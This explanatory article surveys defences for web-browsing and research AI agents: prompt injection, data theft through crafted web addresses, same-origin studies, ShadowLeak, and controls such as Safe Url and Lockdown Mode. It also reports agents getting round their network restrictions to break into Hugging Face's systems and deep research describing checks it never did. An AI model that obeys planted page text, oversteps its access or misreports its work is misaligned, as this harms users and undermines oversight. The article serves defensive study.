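# Safety mitigations for AI agents that browse the web and write research reports

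## What browsing agents do and how web pages can misdirect them

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it has finished a task. Two kinds of agent do much of their work on the open web. A browsing agent, such as the agent mode in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, opens pages and may click, type, make purchases or send messages on the user's behalf. A research agent searches, reads many sources and writes a cited report, usually without acting on any website. OpenAI's deep research, released in February 2025, is an early example.

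Both kinds of agent read text written by strangers, some of whom plant instructions in a web page or email in the hope that a model will carry them out. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Agents also do damage without an attacker, when they exceed their task or make mistakes.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three dehumidifiers and write a short report on which to buy. The agent's software combines this request with the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools, such as one that searches the web and one that opens a page. Together, these form the model's context, the text it uses to produce its next output.

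That output is a search request. The model can only write text, so ordinary software reads the request, queries a search engine and appends the results to the context. The model uses this longer context to write its next action, perhaps to open the first manufacturer's page. The software fetches the page, turns it into text (some agents also use a screenshot) and appends that too. After three product pages, some reviews and a forum thread, the context may hold tens of thousands of words, of which the user wrote perhaps twenty. The model then writes the report. A browsing agent might go on to put the chosen product in a shopping basket and pay.

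OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which reports the product's safety tests and safeguards, describes training the model to search, click, scroll, read files and combine information from many websites into one answer. It also describes the agent as changing course in response to what it finds. This makes the agent useful for research, but it also means that a sentence on a forum page can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

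A model can receive a different version of a web page from the one a person sees. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) built a mock council page about bin collections, planted six instructions in it and asked his own AI system about the bins. Four of the six reached the model as ordinary page text. A human visitor saw a subscription price of £52, while the model received that price and, a few lines further down, an instruction to tell the user that the service was free.

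### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in its context as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the forum post are all in that sequence, and nothing in the mechanism restricts the model to following instructions from the first two. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'".

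Databases have a similar weakness, which programmers can prevent with parameterised queries. A website that looks up a customer by name sends the database a command in the query language SQL. If the programmer builds the command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, a visitor can type something that the database will execute. In a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately, so the database treats the name only as a value, whatever characters it contains. Language models have no equivalent way to keep instructions separate from data. The software developer Simon Willison asked for one in 2022, in the post that named prompt injection, and added a note in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on current models.

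Developers use special markers to label where the user's turn or a tool's output begins, and they train the model to give the user more authority than a web page. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that the way a passage sounds can outweigh its label. They trained a simple classifier to recognise a passage's label from the model's internal activity, using identical passages under every label so that only the label differed. When they then labelled text that sounded like a user as tool output, the classifier mostly identified it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion between tool output and user text was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

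For many tasks, a browsing agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads on web pages and ignore others. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, explains why training the model never to obey anything on a page would be too strict. Agents learn how to use an unfamiliar service from its documentation, and they follow links because a page points to them. Users also make vague requests and expect the agent to fill in the rest from what it finds. Older systems have rules for deciding whether newly arrived code may run, but the paper finds no equivalent in today's agents.

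Opinions differ slightly on how permanent the problem of prompt injection is. David C thinks it may never go away entirely and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that a persistent attacker will always get past defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data, but leaves open whether someone could build a model that provably separates the two. Some designs avoid part of the difficulty by keeping web text away from the model that plans.

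### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. Riley Goodside had already shown that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task and follow an instruction in the text it was meant to translate, even when the prompt warned it about such tricks. Willison pointed out that companies were already building products by adding their customers' text to a prepared prompt. Within days, Twitter users had made a recruitment company's bot threaten the president.

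Those were direct injections, in which the attacker typed into the application. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect injections in *Not what you've signed up for*. In these, the attacker leaves instructions in material the application is likely to retrieve, and the user is the victim. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open, and found that text invisible to the user could change the chatbot's behaviour. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV, which the recruiter's screening system treats as an order to approve the candidate. Developers of browsing agents usually mean the indirect kind when they write "prompt injection" alone.

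Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, although people often confuse the two, as Willison (2024) complained. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, a jailbreak attempts to subvert the safety filters built into the model, typically so that the person typing can get an answer the developer has forbidden. A prompt injection exploits the joining of trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. The difference affects the choice of defence. A filter that looks for forbidden content would not catch an injected instruction to forward an email, because forwarding an email is an acceptable action for an agent and is wrong in this case only because the user did not ask for it.

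### What an injection can do

The mildest result is a wrong answer. OpenAI gives the example of an attacker who gets deep research to recommend the wrong product. In the dehumidifier task, the report would favour whichever seller had planted text on a review page. Greshake and colleagues expected the same technique to produce false summaries, hidden sources and undisclosed advertising, and thought users would be slow to notice because chatbots sound authoritative.

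Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone the user did not intend to have it. An agent can exfiltrate data just by opening a web address, because the address can contain text that the server receives as soon as the agent opens it. In OpenAI's example, a user pastes a secret access key into a programming question, and planted instructions might lead the agent to make a web request that contains the key. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward.

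Unauthorised actions are the widest category, because a browsing agent can do most of what its user can do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated tester discovered. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but while working on it the agent came across a malicious email in the user's inbox and sent the chief executive a resignation letter. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found attacks outside the laboratory, on websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

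Two scans of the public web give a rough idea of how often an agent will meet planted instructions on ordinary pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Site operators had written four-fifths of these themselves. Finds from two other search services brought the total to about 15,300 instructions, about 70% of them in parts of a page's code that browsers do not display. More of the instructions aimed to protect a site's content from AI systems (about 4,000) than to manipulate someone's reputation (about 1,500). A Google scan published in April 2026 found pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. Only a small number of the instructions aimed to steal data, and those were crude, but detections in Google's malicious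 category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Both scans began by searching for known phrasings, so they would have missed anything worded in a new way. Neither covered private email or most social media. The scans are better evidence of how common planted text is in general than of what a determined attacker would send to a chosen victim.

Researchers usually measure vulnerability by the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It can also be the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts. In 5,200 trials with 13 models that summarised web pages, Khodayari and colleagues found that models complied with planted instructions at most 8% of the time. The highest rates came from smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2%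 and 1.1%. These were single attempts with mostly unsophisticated text, and success rates rise when an attacker can keep trying.

### Failures that need no attacker

An agent can overreach by using access or taking steps that nobody authorised. The clearest case so far is the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, OpenAI was running agents in internal tests with some safeguards switched off. The agents used a shared software service to get around their network restrictions, broke into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. They did this in pursuit of their assigned tasks, with no outside attacker directing them. Consumer products run under very different conditions, but a consumer agent could still overreach on a smaller scale, for example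 by ordering a dehumidifier when the user had only asked it to compare them.

False claims about work done are harder to spot, since the report looks the same whether or not the agent did the work. OpenAI's outside testers noticed that deep research sometimes assumed in its written reasoning that it had tools it did not have. A report based on such reasoning can describe a check or calculation the agent never did.

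Harmful compilation can occur even when every source is accurate and every page is harmless. A person's address, relatives, hobbies and past activities may each be public on a different website and reveal little on their own. OpenAI warned that a research agent makes it easier to assemble these details into a comprehensive picture of the person's life, which someone else could then misuse. Defending only against injection doesn't prevent this, because a scanner that looks for planted instructions would find none.

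### How exposure differs between research and browsing agents

A research agent reads more widely. It may open hundreds of search results, and anyone can publish a page that might appear among them. If the agent has no accounts and cannot act on websites, the damage is mostly limited to the report, which may contain a false statement, a slanted recommendation or a dossier on a private person. Theft also becomes possible if the user gives the agent a confidential contract or an access key, because its context then contains both private data and untrusted pages, and it may be able to send the data out by opening a web address.

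Anthropic, which makes a browser extension for its Claude models, gives two reasons why browsing raises the risk. Any page, embedded document or advertisement could contain malicious instructions, and the agent can take many actions that an attacker could exploit, from filling in forms to downloading files. The risk is greater when the agent is logged in to the user's accounts. OpenAI lists forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting files in the cloud among the possible consequences, and advises users to keep the agent logged out whenever the task allows. Willison's three capabilities do not cover all of these harms, as he acknowledged in his *Prompt injection* series (2025), because they describe data theft and not, for example, the deletion of files.

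An agent's risks depend more on what it can access than on whether it is called a research agent or a browsing agent. A research agent that can also search the user's mailbox has much of a browsing agent's risk, and logging a browsing agent out of all accounts removes a good deal of that risk.

### Where in the loop a defence can act

Before the dehumidifier task begins, the user or developer can decide which accounts, sites and tools the agent can use. An agent with no access to a payment card cannot spend money with it. Software outside the model can also block web addresses that the model tries to open. OpenAI prevented deep research from navigating to or constructing arbitrary addresses, so that even if an injection misled the model, it would still be hard to leak a secret.

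When a page arrives, a classifier (a separate model that labels content, for example as malicious or safe) can scan it, and the software can mark it as outside material. The main model's response to the text then depends largely on its training. Anthropic exposes its models to planted instructions in simulated web pages and rewards them for refusing to comply. When the model proposes an action, a fixed rule, a second model or the user can stop it before the software carries it out. When the report is finished, a person or another program can compare its claims with the sources. Logs are useful at every stage. David C expects attackers to need several tries and suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack.

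Training and classifiers make a successful attack less likely, but a limit in ordinary software, if it works as intended, holds even after the model has been fooled. David C would emphasize such limits for that reason. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and treats the model as an operating system treats an unknown program, checking each action against a policy whether the cause is an attacker or the model's own mistake. Writing that policy is the hard part, because a request to "find me a good dehumidifier" does not settle whether the agent may buy one. Turning such loose requests into rules that software can enforce remains an open research problem.

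## Limiting the accounts, sites and tools an agent can reach

Limiting the accounts, sites and tools an agent can reach reduces what an attacker gains by hijacking it. It also restricts what the agent can do for its user, because many useful tasks, such as booking a flight or finding an old receipt, depend on access that an attacker could misuse.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An attacker can use an agent to steal data if it has three capabilities, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content that may contain the attacker's instructions, and a way to send data out. Willison argues that removing one of them is the only reliable protection against this kind of theft, and that the way to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. It is harder to remove from a web agent, because opening a page sends a request to an outside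 server, and that request can carry data. A research agent also has to read untrusted content, so developers often have to remove its access to private data instead.

A single tool can supply more than one of the three conditions that let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An email connection gives the agent access to private messages and exposes it to messages from anyone who knows the user's address. Willison describes a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that supplied all three, because it could read public issue reports, access private code and publish changes. Most vendors fixed such flaws in their own products quickly, usually by closing the outward channel, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from several suppliers.

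Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The rule is based on a 2019 guideline for programmers working on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. That guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes from *Chromium Docs*, allows code to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

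In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because it covers more than data theft, but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without access to any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to include any system that matters to the user's security. An agent without such access could act only somewhere like a sealed test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

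The reply makes the rule consistent, but a developer now has to decide which systems are sensitive, and that is not always obvious. A public forum contains no private information, for example, but a post there in the user's name could embarrass them. Meta also says the rule doesn't address misinformation in the agent's answer, which is the main danger for a research agent with no accounts.

For tasks that need all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that approval works poorly for background tasks. It is researching whether other AI systems could supervise the agent. For now, it prefers human approval and ordinary software limits.

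An agent may also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the internet without access to internal systems, then loses its ability to communicate before it gains that access. The switch has to be one-way because any planted text from the first stage stays in the agent's context.

### A travel agent in four setups

When Google launched auto browse, which lets its Gemini model operate Chrome, it gave the example of a user planning a family trip who asks the agent to compare prices on airline and hotel websites (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). The most important choices for such an agent are whether it can read the user's email and whether it is logged in to the travel sites.

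| Setup | Harms that remain possible | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Logged out, no email | A false or slanted recommendation; a leak of anything the user typed into the request | Member prices, saved traveller details and booking; dates and reference numbers in the inbox |
| Logged out, with email | The same, plus theft of private messages, including password-reset links; with permission to send, messages in the user's name | Member prices, saved traveller details and booking |
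| Logged in to travel sites only, no email | A false or slanted recommendation; a leak of the request or the traveller's profile; unwanted bookings, cancellations or spending | Dates and reference numbers in the inbox |
| Logged in to travel sites, with email | All of the above | Little, apart from the time needed to supervise the agent |

Adding email to the logged-out agent completes the trifecta, because a mail connector has its own access to the mailbox. Logging the browser out of every website does not restrict that access.

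The third setup is hard to arrange in an everyday browser. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent can use the same sites as the user, including those where the user is signed in. If the user is signed in to webmail, the agent may be able to open the inbox even without a mail connector.

Only the first setup satisfies the Rule of Two without further controls. For a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details, Meta would require human confirmation of every action, such as making a reservation, and would limit which web addresses the agent can request. The user could also split the task between two sessions. One looks up the travel dates in the mailbox, and the user types them into a fresh, logged-out session that searches the web. The email session still reads strangers' messages alongside private ones,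 so it must not be able to send anything or open links.

### Controls in current products

Logged-out browsing is the simplest control. ChatGPT Atlas has a logged-out mode, in which the agent can act on websites without the user's credentials. In an October 2025 post that Willison reproduces, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that the logged-in mode was most appropriate for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. He said that asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart was generally safer than making an open-ended request to review the user's email and do whatever was needed. Willison liked the logged-out mode but thought it unfair to expect most users to judge when logging in is safe.

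Google's Gemini Spark assistant can work in the user's own Chrome or in a separate, new remote browser. Google says that in the user's Chrome, the assistant can access sites where the user is signed in. In the remote browser, when a website prompts for a login, the task stops until the user takes over.

A separate browser profile lets the user give an agent access to some logged-in accounts but not others. Each profile stores its own cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a signed-in visitor, so a travel profile can hold only an airline login. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. The extension takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and anything visible in them becomes part of the conversation.

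Google's password manager can sign Gemini in to a site without showing it the password. A hijacked agent therefore can't reveal the password, but once signed in, it can still do anything the account allows.

Per-site permissions limit where the agent can act. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes an older side panel in which the agent lists the websites it intends to use, and the user has to approve any others. The newer panel defaults to an automatic mode, which screens each action for danger and interrupts the user only when needed. Users can switch to a manual mode to decide for themselves whether to allow a single action, allow everything on a site, or refuse.

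Limiting an agent to one site protects other sites, but it doesn't protect the user from text planted on the permitted site, which could be in a stranger's review on a hotel's page. Even after a user has chosen to always allow actions on a site, Claude in Chrome asks again before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation.

Blocklists can block whole categories of site. Claude in Chrome cannot open adult sites or known piracy sites, and it asks before opening financial ones. During the pilot it also blocked financial services, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. Anthropic says its lists are unlikely to be complete. An allowlist avoids this problem by blocking every site that nobody has approved. Companies can impose one on their employees' agents, and Anthropic recommends a restrictive one to organisations with sensitive data. An allowlist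 suits an agent that works in five known business tools much better than one that has to search the open web.

Read-only connections let an agent read data without changing it. A read-only mail connection prevents the agent from sending or deleting messages. It does not prevent data theft if the agent can also browse, since the agent could read a message and then send its contents to a website. Read-only access would have prevented the agent from publishing private code through the GitHub connector, though the agent might still have been able to publish it through another tool in the same session.

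Developers also forbid some actions. Claude in Chrome may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files in any mode. Anthropic's list of prohibited actions also includes "completing instructions from emails or web content". No simple software rule could enforce that prohibition, because the model or a classifier has to recognise such instructions first. Anyone assessing a product should ask which prohibitions ordinary software enforces and which depend on a model's judgement.

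### How an agent can undo the same-origin policy

Browsers already keep websites apart through the same-origin policy, introduced in 1995, which prevents a script (a program that a web page runs in the visitor's browser) from reading data from a page with a different origin. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port. Two pages on one site normally share an origin, but the http and https versions of a page have different origins, as do addresses with and without "www". Scripts on a malicious site open in one tab therefore cannot read the bank balance shown in another.

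The policy also applies within a single tab. Many pages embed smaller pages, called frames, often to show advertisements. If a frame comes from another origin, its scripts cannot read the surrounding page.

The same-origin policy restricts only automated transfers between sites, so people can still copy text from one site to another. An agent makes automated transfers that the policy was not designed to catch. It can read one page, keep the text in its context and type it into another page without any script crossing between them. If a malicious site can get the agent to do this, the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) put it in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*.

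The two University of Washington researchers tested seven products in late January and early February 2026: Brave Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI mode and Perplexity's Comet. They built harmless pages in which a person named the animals she liked, and placed them on two domains. They then prompted each agent by hand to see what it could read, what it could do on a page and what it remembered from earlier chats. They did not try to develop sophisticated injections.

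Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could all read frames from other origins and type into a page at the user's request. An attacker would need only a working injection to steal data through them. On Atlas, the researchers completed thefts in which the outer page took text from the frame and in which the frame took text from the outer page. Theft by the frame is the greater worry, because sites with private data usually prevent other sites from embedding them but may carry embedded advertisements.

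The researchers found no injection that worked on the other three products. In their basic test of obedience, the user's own prompt told the agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. This is weak evidence either way, because a real victim would not give that prompt and a real attacker would write more persuasive instructions.

Claude for Chrome had the most powerful access. It could run its own code inside pages, including frames from other origins, and read a password that the page displayed as dots. Roesner and Kohlbrenner specifically caution users against it on the project's website.

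The remaining products were safer largely because they did less. Brave, Edge, Firefox and Atlas without agent mode did not read frames, even those from the same origin. Firefox gave the model only the outer page's text, and only when the user clicked a button to summarise the page. Edge's Copilot read other open tabs without asking, but could not type or click.

Comet's memory also carried information between sites. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed animals from several pages it had visited earlier. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that a fake banking site could exploit this without any injection. If the agent remembers the site's false telephone number but not its source, it may later give the user that number as the bank's.

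All the vendors had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers considered thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a complete prompt injection attack. Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared. The University of Washington later reported that Perplexity had also declined the report and that Anthropic and Firefox never responded. Microsoft, whose browser was among the more restrictive, helped fund the work through gifts.

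*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with injections, which the Washington study did not. The researchers had agents handle private information on one imitation website and then visit another that contained planted text. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, copied the private data to the second site in 99 of 150 runs. Comet also leaked data with each of the three models they tried, so its earlier refusals had not shown that it was safe. They ran the commercial browsers only three times on each pair of site types, which is too few to compare the pairs.

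Agents sometimes leaked private data from one page to another without an attacker. Wang and colleagues asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, to summarise a page that had a private page embedded in a frame, and to write the summary into a text box. The agent copied the private data into the summary every time. They saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other and an attacker had not planted any text.

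### Chrome's origin sets

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Applied strictly, the policy would make most agents useless, because tasks such as comparing flights and hotels require information from several sites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's compromise, Agent Origin Sets, which limits each task to a list of relevant origins.

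The planning model proposes which origins it needs, and a separate component, which Parker calls a gating function, decides whether they are relevant. The gating function does not see untrusted web content, so text on a page cannot influence it directly. Chrome then keeps two sets of origins for the session: read-only origins, where the agent may only read pages, and read-writable origins, where it may also click and type.

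When an agent plans a family trip, a travel blog might be read-only and an airline's site read-writable. An advertiser's frame on the blog and the user's bank would be in neither set. Chrome would not show the frame to the model, so any instructions planted there would have no effect. The agent may share what it reads only with read-writable origins.

When the agent tries to open a hotel site outside the readable set, a variant of Chrome's action-checking model decides whether the site fits the user's task before Chrome adds the origin and loads the page. The same check applies when a page itself tries to send the browser to a new origin. A fixed rule also limits model-written web addresses to known public ones. The user can share an open page with the agent, but text on that page cannot add origins without the gating function's approval. Chrome similarly separates read calls from write calls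 for tools other than websites.

Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive site, such as a banking or medical site. It checks the destination against a fixed list, so this safeguard works even if every model involved has made a mistake, provided that the site is on the list.

Google's first release tracked only the read-writable set. This may explain why Gemini could read frames from other origins when the Washington researchers tested Chrome some weeks later. Google now tells users that the agent restricts its activity to relevant websites and actions, but its help page does not mention a separate read-only set.

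Even the full design depends on Chrome judging correctly which sites are relevant to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome makes that judgement and how well it withstands malicious input. Data can also leak when the judgement is correct. If the trip requires both the user's webmail and a hotel site where the agent may type, Chrome will approve both, and the agent could copy private email into the hotel site.

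Wang and colleagues propose tracking the data instead. Their system, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin and applies the same labels to any text the model produces from it. Before the agent writes labelled data to a different origin, the software stops and asks the user. In their tests, this eliminated the leaks and increased running time by 2% to 6%. The drawback is that it interrupts the user more often. An agent copying a flight's arrival time from the airline's site into a hotel's booking form would have to ask first, while Chrome's origin sets would allow the transfer if both sites were on the list.

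## Restricting which web addresses an agent may open

Lists of permitted sites, such as Chrome's origin sets, work best when someone can predict which sites a task needs. A research agent follows links to sites nobody predicted, and opening any of those links can leak data. Developers therefore also restrict individual addresses or keep the agent off the live web.

### How an address carries data

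Sites routinely put search terms, dates and display settings after a question mark in a page's address, and most servers accept any other text there too.

Suppose a user has told an agent that her order number is TEAPOT-4471, a dummy secret, and the agent then opens this invented address:

`reviews.example/dehumidifiers?note=TEAPOT-4471`

The server receives all of it. It may return an ordinary page of dehumidifier reviews, so nothing looks wrong to the user, but the order number stays in the server's log, where the site's owner can read it.

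This can happen without anyone clicking a link. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that the software may make the request in the background when it loads an image or prepares a link preview. The model can leak the order number this way without mentioning it in the chat.

Restricting which addresses an agent may open protects against data theft whatever the data looks like. Scanning outgoing requests for secrets is unreliable, according to *The Framing Gap* (2026), a paper on data theft from agents that use tools, because the scanner has to recognise the secret and an attacker can get the model to disguise it. The paper adds that restricting addresses makes an agent less useful when the task requires open access to the web, as most research does.

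### Deep research's address rule and offline Python tool

When OpenAI released deep research, it barred the model from visiting or constructing arbitrary addresses. Under this rule, the agent in the example could not add the order number to the review page's address.

Deep research can also write and run Python code, for instance to calculate what percentage of the gold medals at the 2012 Olympics went to Sweden. Code can open web addresses too, so a rule that covered only the browsing tool would not stop the agent from opening them through code. OpenAI runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with no internet access. The model can still give the code figures from a web page and read the result.

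OpenAI published no test of the address rule. Its injection tests for deep research covered five kinds of attack, all meant to change the agent's answer or divert it to an irrelevant task rather than to extract data.

### ShadowLeak

In June 2025 the security company Radware reported to OpenAI that its deep research agent could leak a user's email. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), published that September after OpenAI had fixed the flaw, describes the attack. When a user connected the agent to Gmail and asked it to summarise the day's messages or research a topic in the inbox, one malicious email could make it send names, addresses and internal company information to a server the attacker controlled. The user did not have to open the email or click anything. The simplest version of the attack worked about half the time, and Radware's refined version worked considerably more often.

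The data left in a web request, the kind of leak that OpenAI's February rule was supposed to prevent. Radware does not discuss the rule or explain why it failed. The product had also changed since OpenAI's original safety report, which described an agent that searched the web and read files supplied by the user, not one connected to a mailbox.

Many organisations send their staff's internet traffic through a gateway that blocks unapproved sites and scans outgoing traffic for confidential data. In earlier attacks of this type, the chat application on the employee's own device made the request, so the organisation had at least some traffic to inspect. In ShadowLeak, the agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so neither the request nor the stolen data crossed the employer's network. The employer could not have seen the theft, and even a strict company list of approved sites would not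 have stopped it. Address restrictions for an agent that runs in a vendor's cloud have to operate in that cloud, so the customer usually depends on the vendor to provide them.

Radware, which sells protection for agents, recommends logging every action an agent takes and using separate accounts for reading and acting. A customer can log every action only if the agent's vendor supplies the logs.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*, and Radware confirmed that the attack no longer worked. Radware had demonstrated the attack only on Gmail, but said that deep research could also read other services, including Google Drive, Outlook, Microsoft Teams and GitHub. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that Radware's Zvika Babo told OpenAI in September 2025 about further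 vulnerabilities that exposed data from several of these services. OpenAI fixed those in mid-December.

### Checking links against a public index

Researchers had warned about leaks through web addresses long before ShadowLeak. The security blogger behind Embrace The Red reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023 (*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*). Microsoft restricted image loading in Bing Chat that May, and OpenAI added a first link check to ChatGPT in December. Outsiders could not tell how OpenAI's check decided which addresses were safe. The blogger found ways around it and found that the company's Mac and iPhone apps did not use it.

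In January 2026 OpenAI explained its current check in a post and an accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. The check is based on the argument that an address that already exists on the public web, independently of any user's conversation, is unlikely to contain that user's private data.

To find such addresses, OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that scans public pages and records the addresses it encounters, as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to conversations or accounts. Before an agent loads an address automatically, software checks whether that exact address is in the crawler's index. The crawler may well have recorded `reviews.example/dehumidifiers`, in which case the agent can open it. It would not have recorded the version ending in TEAPOT-4471, because that order number had never appeared in public.

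If the address is not in the index, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may share information from the conversation. The warning includes the address so the user can inspect it. Addresses the user has typed into the chat also appear to count as safe for that chat, according to Embrace The Red.

OpenAI considered using a list of trusted sites but found two faults with it. First, many reputable sites have redirects, addresses that immediately forward the visitor somewhere else, so a request that begins at a trusted site can end at an attacker's. Radware mentions one such case, EchoLeak, in which private data reached an attacker through a Microsoft Teams address that the victim's organisation trusted. Second, people visit far more sites than any list contains, so a strict list would produce frequent false alarms, and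 users who see many of those learn to click through them.

The index reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them. It may not yet include a news story from the last hour. It probably also lacks documents shared through private links and hotel results pages for particular dates, whose addresses the site creates when someone searches. In each case the agent has to find another source or interrupt the user. OpenAI's post includes no figures for how often this happens, so it is hard to judge how disruptive the check is in practice.

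OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking user data through the address itself. A page in the index can still contain false information or planted instructions. OpenAI's paper acknowledges that small leaks through permitted addresses also remain possible. The check protects only features whose developers remember to use it. Embrace The Red raises this concern because the earlier version had gaps.

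### Treating injection like social engineering

OpenAI's post *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) explains the reasoning behind these restrictions. The company has found that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access. A planted message may look like a routine request from a colleague. Recognising it as malicious is then about as hard as recognising a lie, often without the background knowledge that would expose it. OpenAI therefore tries to limit what an attacker can achieve if the agent believes the message.

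The post compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will invent a grievance or make threats, and the employer expects the worker to be fooled now and then. Training helps, but the employer also has software that flags suspicious emails and caps refunds, which limits how much money the company can lose when a worker is fooled. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person in the agent's position should have, and to build those.

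OpenAI decides where to put controls by looking for sources and sinks. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as a web page or an email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, and a research agent can't work without sources, so OpenAI's link check, called Safe Url, controls a sink.

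Most attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT are attempts to send secret information from the conversation to an outsider. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail because it has trained the agent to refuse. If the agent tries to send the information anyway, Safe Url either shows the user what the agent is about to send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url covers the pages an agent opens in the Atlas browser and in deep research. It also covers deep research's searches, since a search query can also carry private text to an outside company. OpenAI does not report how often Safe Url has intervened or failed.

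A limit on leaks has to stop nearly all of them before it offers much protection to someone with a valuable secret, because a stolen password is as useful to a thief after one leak as after fifty. This weakens the comparison with refunds, which an employer can cap at £50 each while accepting the occasional loss.

### Lockdown Mode

Users with secrets to protect can turn on Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that stops all live browsing in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting in February for organisations whose staff are likely targets, such as executives and security teams. The company began extending it to personal accounts in June, although it says most users do not need it.

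In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI already holds. No live request leaves the company's network, so the owner of `reviews.example` would not receive an order number or learn that someone had read the dehumidifier page. Missing pages must not be fetched on demand, because that would require a live request. Search results can therefore be out of date or missing.

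OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists what else the user loses:

- Deep research and agent mode are unavailable.
- ChatGPT cannot retrieve images from the web and may not display images in ordinary replies.
- ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, although it can work on files that the user uploads.
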